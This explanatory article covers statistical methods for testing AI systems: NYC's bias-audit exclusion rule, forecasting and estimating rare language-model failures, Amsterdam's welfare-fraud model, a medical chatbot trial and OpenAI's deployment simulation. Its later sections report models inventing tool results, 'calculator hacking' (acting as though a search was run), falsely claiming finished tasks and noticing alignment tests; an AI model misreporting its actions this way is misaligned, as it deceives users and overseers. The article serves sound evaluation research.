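In the rule's worked example, Native American or Alaska Native women are the only one of the 14 groups with an impact ratio below four-fifths, at 0.789. There are 17 women in this group, 0.7% of the applicants, and the tool picked 7 of them. The rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means 51 people or fewer. Native American or Alaska Native men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women are also below that limit. If an auditor left out all three groups, the lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, and the tool would appear to pass for everyone.

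The exclusion has a good statistical defense. One more selection would raise these women's ratio to about 0.90, and one fewer would lower it to about 0.68. If the tool gave them the same chance as white men, who had the highest selection rate (52.2%), it would still pick 7 or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. If it gave everyone that chance, at least one of the three smallest groups would have a ratio below four-fifths by luck close to half the time, so an auditor who failed tools on such evidence would fail many fair ones.

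However, a small sample can hide discrimination as well as suggest it. If the tool's true selection rate for these women were 60% of the rate for white men, a sample this size would still show a ratio above four-fifths about one time in eight. A 95% confidence interval for the women's true selection rate runs from 18% to 67%, which gives an impact ratio between 0.35 and 1.29 when divided by the rate for white men. So the sample is consistent with either severe discrimination against these women or a preference for them.

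Kearns and colleagues build a similar tolerance into their definition of fairness. They multiply a group's share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below a chosen limit γ:

(share of population) × |overall rate − group's rate| ≤ γ

For the 17 women, this gives 0.0066 × 0.064, or about 0.0004. For white men, who did better than average, it gives about 0.0075. Even if the tool had rejected all 17 women, the figure for them would have been only about 0.003. Kearns and colleagues point out that some such allowance is necessary because nobody can estimate rates for tiny groups precisely. But a measure like this, while protecting large groups from moderate unfairness, can allow extreme unfairness to a very small one.

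New York's cutoff is a percentage, but the precision of an estimate depends on the number of people. The rule's other worked example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. They make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio from four people. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a fairly precise estimate. A cutoff based on the number of people, or on the width of the confidence interval, would make more sense.

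In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue that the city should drop the 2% exclusion because it leaves out groups that the law is supposed to protect. They work for a company that sells audit software, so they have an interest in how the rule develops. Using census figures, they show that in an applicant pool that matched New York's population, six of the rule's 14 groups would fall below 2%, including men and women of two or more races.

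An auditor who excludes a group must still justify the exclusion and publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. Someone could also combine the figures from several audits of the same tool. Suppose ten employers each had 17 applicants from this group and the tool picked 7 every time. The selection rate would still be 41%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 34% to 49%. That would be good evidence that the tool selects these women at a lower rate than white men, but not enough to show that their ratio is below four-fifths.

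### What a thousand clean tests show

Evaluators of AI models have the same problem with kinds of prompt. Suppose an evaluator gives a model n prompts and sees no failures. The failure rate in use could still be above zero, so the evaluator asks how high it could be without making a clean result very unlikely. If each prompt has a probability p of causing a failure and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

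(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. That result is consistent with as many as 3 million failures in a billion conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests with no failures. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, public use is now so widespread that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen fairly often.

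This calculation favors the tester because it assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real use, that the tests are independent, and that the grader notices every failure. The tests aren't independent if the evaluator wrote 20 prompts and then made 50 slightly different versions of each.

Now suppose the failures are concentrated in one kind of prompt. Say that 0.5% of a chatbot's conversations are in a language in which its safety training works poorly, and that the model fails in 40% of them. The overall failure rate is

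0.005 × 0.40 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Suppose 0.5% of the prompts a model receives are in one language, and the model fails on 40% of those prompts and on no others. A random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about five in that language, and the chance that the evaluator sees no failure is 0.998^1,000, or about 13.5%. Over a billion conversations, the model would fail 2 million times, always with speakers of that language. If the evaluator instead tested just ten prompts in that language, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

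 (The first factor stands for zero failures and equals 1.)

Language is an obvious trait by which to split prompts, but it is hard to handle well. Translating an English test set is the simplest method and makes scores comparable across languages, but the prompts still reflect what English speakers ask. A Swahili speaker may use different slang, mix two languages in a sentence or ask about local medicines and laws. The grader also has to work in each language. If an AI grader overlooks bad medical advice in Swahili, the model's safety score in Swahili will be too high. Splitting prompts by other traits as well leaves few of each kind. With 20 languages, 10 topics and 5 conversation lengths, there are 1,000 kinds of prompt, so a test of 1,000 prompts has room for only one of each.

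Failures can also cluster on details that no one would think to list. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took simple school mathematics problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, one small model made about 82% of its errors on versions that contained the fraction 2/7. The researchers found this by trying every combination, which was possible because each problem had only a few slots to fill. Real prompts have no such slots, and there are too many possible texts to try them all. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, allows about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

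### Forecasting the worst prompt

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A test that records one answer per prompt misses this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior. If 3 of 1,000 answers to a prompt are harmful, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%.

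Small probabilities add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. But much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce one, and a small test will probably miss the worst of these. Jones and colleagues use the worst prompts in the test to estimate how likely the worst untested prompts are to produce a harmful answer.

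They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other records, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at the high end:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

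The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

They then turn the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Here is a simplified example that draws the line through two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The line then has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58, and it gives these forecasts:

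| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 25.6% | Forecast |

No prompt in the test was likely to produce a harmful answer, and an evaluator who sampled one answer per prompt might have seen none. But among a million prompts, the worst one would produce a harmful answer about a quarter of the time.

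To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests on each of 19 topics where a model should withhold dangerous technical information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

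Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out every other answer that gives the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled actual answers, the method was right in 75% of its predictions about whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time.

The forecast also assumes that prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they studied only a change in the number of prompts, not in their kind. In the language example above, an English-only test would give a line that describes only English prompts, so extending it to a billion conversations would not predict failures in the language where the model fails.

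Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that this can happen even with a true random sample, if it is too small to include a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

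They argue that a better forecasting formula can't solve this, because a model's behavior on common prompts may reveal little about its behavior on rare ones. Instead, they train the model itself so that its worst cases follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst cases less risky. So far the evidence comes from small models and simple settings.

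### Measuring failures that almost never happen

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure rare failures directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. On the usual test, which takes each model's single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference that the usual test did not show.

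These percentages depend heavily on the grader, which was another AI model. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the tested model never does anything wrong. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Anyone who measures very rare failures needs a grader whose errors are even rarer, or people to check the answers it flags.

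Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt also takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating how often rare events happen. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. The unsafe version gives the answer 1,000 times as often, so the evaluator counts each appearance as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 samples the answer appears about 50 times, which counts as 0.05 failures. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the direct method.

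They also had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. This could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, until the event becomes common enough to observe. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated runs typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for events so rare, but the models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and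 2.6 billion parameters, because the researchers needed small models to establish the true probabilities.

Both methods need access to the inside of the model, which outside evaluators seldom have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It works in rounds. It might keep the tenth of prompts with the worst results, generate variations on them, keep the worst tenth of those, and so on. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of the original distribution. With as few as 200 tests, the method found and measured extremely long answers from two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

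But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, made by turning random numbers into strings of words. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often something will happen in real use. Testers using any of these methods still need to know what people will ask.

### Random, stratified and adversarial samples

An evaluator can choose prompts in three main ways. A random sample takes them from real use, each with the same chance. A stratified sample divides use into kinds and takes a set number from each. An adversarial sample consists of prompts that someone chose or wrote because they seemed likely to cause a failure. Here is what each would do with 1,000 prompts in the language example, where 0.5% of conversations are in the language in which the model fails 40% of the time:

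| Sample | Prompts in that language | Chance of seeing no failure | Can it show how common failure is in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 5 | 13.5% | Yes, but imprecisely |
| Stratified, with 100 prompts in each of ten languages including this one | 100 | Almost zero | Yes, if the evaluator knows each language's share of use |
| Adversarial | As many as the testers think of trying | Unknown | No |

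The stratified sample gives by far the best estimate for the language, but only because the evaluator already knew to include that language. To get the overall failure rate, the evaluator multiplies the failure rate for each kind of prompt by its share of use and adds up the results. Without this weighting, a stratified test would greatly overstate the overall rate, since the language makes up 10% of the test but only 0.5% of use.

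Testers can draw a random sample of prompts without listing which kinds to include, and the sample can reveal changes that nobody was looking for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared random ChatGPT conversations with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed substantially with a new model, predictions based on the random conversations were right about whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts. Random sampling can still miss behavior that occurs in fewer than about 0.003% of conversations.

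An adversarial sample is the best way to find out whether a failure is possible. But as Yang and colleagues note, finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often it occurs. A red team that breaks a model 50 times in 1,000 attempts has not measured a 5% failure rate, because a more skilled team might have succeeded 500 times, and ordinary users might never type anything similar.

The rate at which ordinary users would come across a failure can understate how often it will happen after release, because people who learn about a weakness may change their prompts to exploit it. This is less of a problem for disparity audits under New York's rule, which fixes the groups, since a job applicant can't easily move from one group to another to exploit a weakness in the tool. With AI models, a user can change a prompt in seconds, and nobody can write a complete list of the kinds of prompt.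 Suppose that on a service with 50 million conversations a day, ordinary users would trigger a certain weakness once in 10 million conversations, or five times a day. If 1,000 people learn about it online and each use it ten times a day, they will trigger it 10,000 times a day, even though the model hasn't changed.

A cutoff like New York's 2% would therefore be a poor choice for safety evaluations. On the same service, it would let an evaluator ignore a kind of prompt that occurs nearly a million times a day. A cutoff would also have to depend on how severe the harm is. A 1% chance of a rude answer may be tolerable in a rare kind of conversation, while a much smaller chance of serious help with an attack may not be.

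The three ways of sampling work best together. When a red team finds a weakness, the evaluator can describe the kind of prompt that triggers it, write or collect a few hundred varied examples, and measure how often the model fails on them. The evaluator can then check past conversations to see how common that kind of prompt has been. For accidental failures, multiplying the failure rate by the frequency of the prompt gives a reasonable estimate of how often they will happen. For deliberate misuse, past frequency is closer to a minimum, so it makes more sense to ask how much effort an attacker needs and how much damage one success could do.

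## Testing in the setting where the system will be used

A test can measure the right harm on a good sample of inputs and still give a misleading result, because the system will be used in a different setting after release. The setting includes the staff who act on the system's output, the users who decide what to tell it, the tools it can use and the consequences of its mistakes. A test that leaves these out is cheaper and safer to run, but it may not predict what happens in use.

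### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. These investigations can delay money the applicant needs, and more than half of them find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

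In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Officials had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a childcare benefits scandal that involved an algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

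Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also consulted academics, a consulting firm and a council that represented welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, a news organization that investigated the project, concludes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that Amsterdam followed all the usual advice on responsible AI.

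The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the model, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

A model's flags can become much less accurate if fewer applications deserve an investigation in real use than in the test data. Suppose a model flags half of the applications that deserve an investigation and 30% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve an investigation, the model flags 250 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 38% of its flags are mistakes. If only 70 of 1,000 deserve one, it flags 35 correctly and 279 wrongly, so 89% of its flags are mistakes. The developer can raise the score at which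 the model flags an application, but needs to know what real applications look like to choose the right score.

For a more realistic test, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

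The city took the unusual step of running the same check on its caseworkers. They were biased too, but in the other direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### One model, four measures of fairness

Whether the first model looked unfair to non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four:

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
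|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many of all applicants did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | How many of all applicants did it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | How many of the applicants with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | How many of the applicants it flagged had nothing to investigate? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

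Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The model flagged 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 177 of those flagged had nothing to investigate. It flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 137 of those flagged had nothing to investigate. The model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants per 1,000, but a smaller share of its non-Dutch flags were wrong (33%, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants).

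This can happen because the two groups had different rates of problems, at least according to the labels. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved an investigation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes, and every measure except the share flagged would make the model look fairer to these applicants than it was.

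The city chose the false positive share because a wrongful investigation harms the person investigated, and officials wanted every group to bear that burden equally. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. Someone could answer that a flag should be equally reliable for every group, which an equal false discovery rate would ensure.

The city's measure also understates the gap among applicants who had done nothing wrong. In that group, applicants who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants (43.88% against 25.86%). The city's measure, the false positive share, showed a gap of only 29% because it divides by all applicants, including those who deserved an investigation.

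### A correction that did not last

To correct the bias, the city used reweighting, which gives some training cases more influence than others. Among past cases that deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among cases that did not deserve an investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data.

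The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, since the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a Dutch government register, stated before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive traits.

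But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and people who were not parents also grew. The city had not checked for bias against people with children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to a subgroup such as women with a migration background.

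According to Lighthouse Reports, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600, from June to August 2023. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

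The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold suited the training data, which had a high share of suspicious cases. This likely explains the increase in investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain because the pilot differed from the first test in several ways. The pilot's applicants had applied more than a year later, and the city had changed the model in between.

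The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot more favorably. It says the pilot ran from April to August and that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. It calls the analysis of bias inconclusive.

The pilot was small enough to make an inconclusive result plausible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and about 98 women (12.2%), a rate 22% higher for women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on totals calculated by the city, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

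The sources also disagree about whether the pilot compared the model with human reviewers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. Without a comparison, it is hard to know how much of the bias came from the model. Caseworkers, too, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the result might partly reflect who applied that summer or how investigators judged them.

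One reading of the pilot is that the tests failed. In the tests, the model was fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, so a city that relied on those results would have used it to screen every application. The other reading is that the staged approach worked. The city tried the model for a few months, couldn't rule out discrimination, and stopped before the model's mistakes could harm many more people.

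The second reading is fair to the officials, but it doesn't make the earlier tests evidence of how the model would perform in use. It also depends on someone being willing to stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. When the city stopped, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

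### Chatbots that did better without their users

A randomized trial avoids the problem of a missing comparison by assigning people at random to use the system or do without it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial on chatbots and medical questions. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of a health problem and said what kind of care they needed and which conditions they suspected. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

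Participants in three groups each used one AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

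The comparison between models and people may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people answering the same questions, and it shows that the chatbots did not help.

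Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, well below their results when tested without users, partly because users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Accuracy fell further when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and users' final answers were only slightly more accurate. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

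Cheaper tests did not predict these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to real users' results. The simulated patients also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

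The trial took place in 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Participants also imagined their symptoms, so they lacked the worry and firsthand knowledge of someone who is ill. The figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for current chatbots. But because much of the failure came from what users left out and what they did with the answers, higher exam scores can't show that newer models have solved the problem, though another trial could.

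### Replaying real conversations

A developer can't run a trial for everything people do with a chatbot, but it does have records of how they used the previous model. Deployment simulation uses these records to estimate how often an unreleased model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did it in five steps:

1. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest, including the current model's reply.
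2. The new model wrote its own reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.
4. For each kind they wanted to track, the researchers fixed the instructions for an AI grader and counted how often it found that behavior. This frequency was their forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

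For example, if the grader finds 30 invented search results in 200,000 replies, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. The researchers express the error as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual rate, actual rate / forecast)

The error is 1.5 whether the actual rate turns out to be 10 or 22.5 per 100,000.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a study that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The median error of its predictions was a factor of 1.5.

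### How good the forecasts were

The most important question for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts that OpenAI usually tests with did so in 7 (54%). The simulation's advantage rests on these 13 cases, in each of which the frequency of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model failed on any of those prompts, so the test showed no direction of change.

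These percentages somewhat overstate how useful the simulation is before a release, because nobody knows then which behaviors will change by that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include both impressive successes and bad misses. Here are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

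| Misbehavior | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was too low by a factor of 21. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about 3.

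To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in reality, so any remaining difference had to come from the technical environment. Most of the largest errors came from this environment. With a perfect copy of it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed the fault, but have not yet shown that the next set of forecasts is free of such errors.

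The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The data did not support it. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

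Assuming that nothing will change compares well with the simulation when most things stay much the same, but it can never warn of a new danger. A developer might therefore still prefer the simulation, as long as they are suspicious of any single forecast, whether alarming or reassuring.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results but too late to inform the release. The first set beat neither the no-change assumption nor the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin. The second set beat the difficult prompts by a significant margin, but not the no-change assumption. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look like worse predictors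 than they were. With the correction, the second set's lead over the difficult prompts was only just significant, and the researchers do not count it as confirmation.

Simulation can also reveal misbehavior that no one had thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit showed that simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. This is a single success with a fairly common behavior. OpenAI knew of no other new kind of misbehavior in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

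Another advantage is that real conversations give a model few signs that it is in a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests. Its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

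### Agents, outside auditors and missing conversations

Simulation is harder for AI agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. An agent's next step depends on files and websites that change as it works. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the evaluators want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

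They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. With a basic imitation, the model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

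Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's records, so the researchers also tried making predictions from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. These predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, they were right about which would behave better.

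*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is close enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehavior most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages.

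Even the main study, which drew on OpenAI's own records, excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and traffic from other companies' products built on the models. People may well use temporary chats for the things they least want on record, including requests that a safety evaluator would most like to see. A forecast that is accurate for the conversations in the study could therefore be wrong for the ones it excluded.

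OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

The method also replays only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But a replay can't show what a person would have done with the new reply. In the medical trial, a grader who read only the models' messages would have found a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but would not have known that most users then gave a wrong answer.

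### Choosing among four kinds of test

Amsterdam's pilot was a form of staged release, in which a developer gives a system to a few people first and to more people only if the results are good. OpenAI similarly tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small share of users. It released GPT-5.6 over several weeks, at first only to users whom the White House had approved, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. A staged release can limit the damage from a bad model, but it tests the model only if someone measures what happens during each stage.

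| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main costs | Risk to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Whether a known failure is possible, including very rare and severe ones | How often it happens in use | Writing prompts and checking graders | Almost none |
| Deployment simulation | How common many failures will be, and some new ones | Very rare failures, new uses, and what users do next | Building the simulation, then computing power | Mainly to privacy |
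| Trial with users | Whether people do better with the system than without it | Tasks outside the trial, and harms that grow over repeated use | Recruiting participants and several weeks' work | Low if the cases are imaginary |
| Staged release | What happens with real users, staff and consequences | Failures too rare or slow to appear in the first stage | Monitoring, delay and the means to reverse the release | Real harm to the first users |

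Offline tests remain the best way to look for failures that are too dangerous to discover during a staged release, such as a model helping with a biological weapon. But their scores are a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts for GPT-5.6 do not represent average use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also reported estimates based on real user traffic.

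A trial with users need not be too expensive for a developer to repeat. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, though this leaves out the doctors' and researchers' time. Time is the greater obstacle. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, but GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after about a month. A developer could still reuse the scenarios and the control group's results and recruit new participants for each major model, at least for uses such as medical advice where a mistake could be serious.

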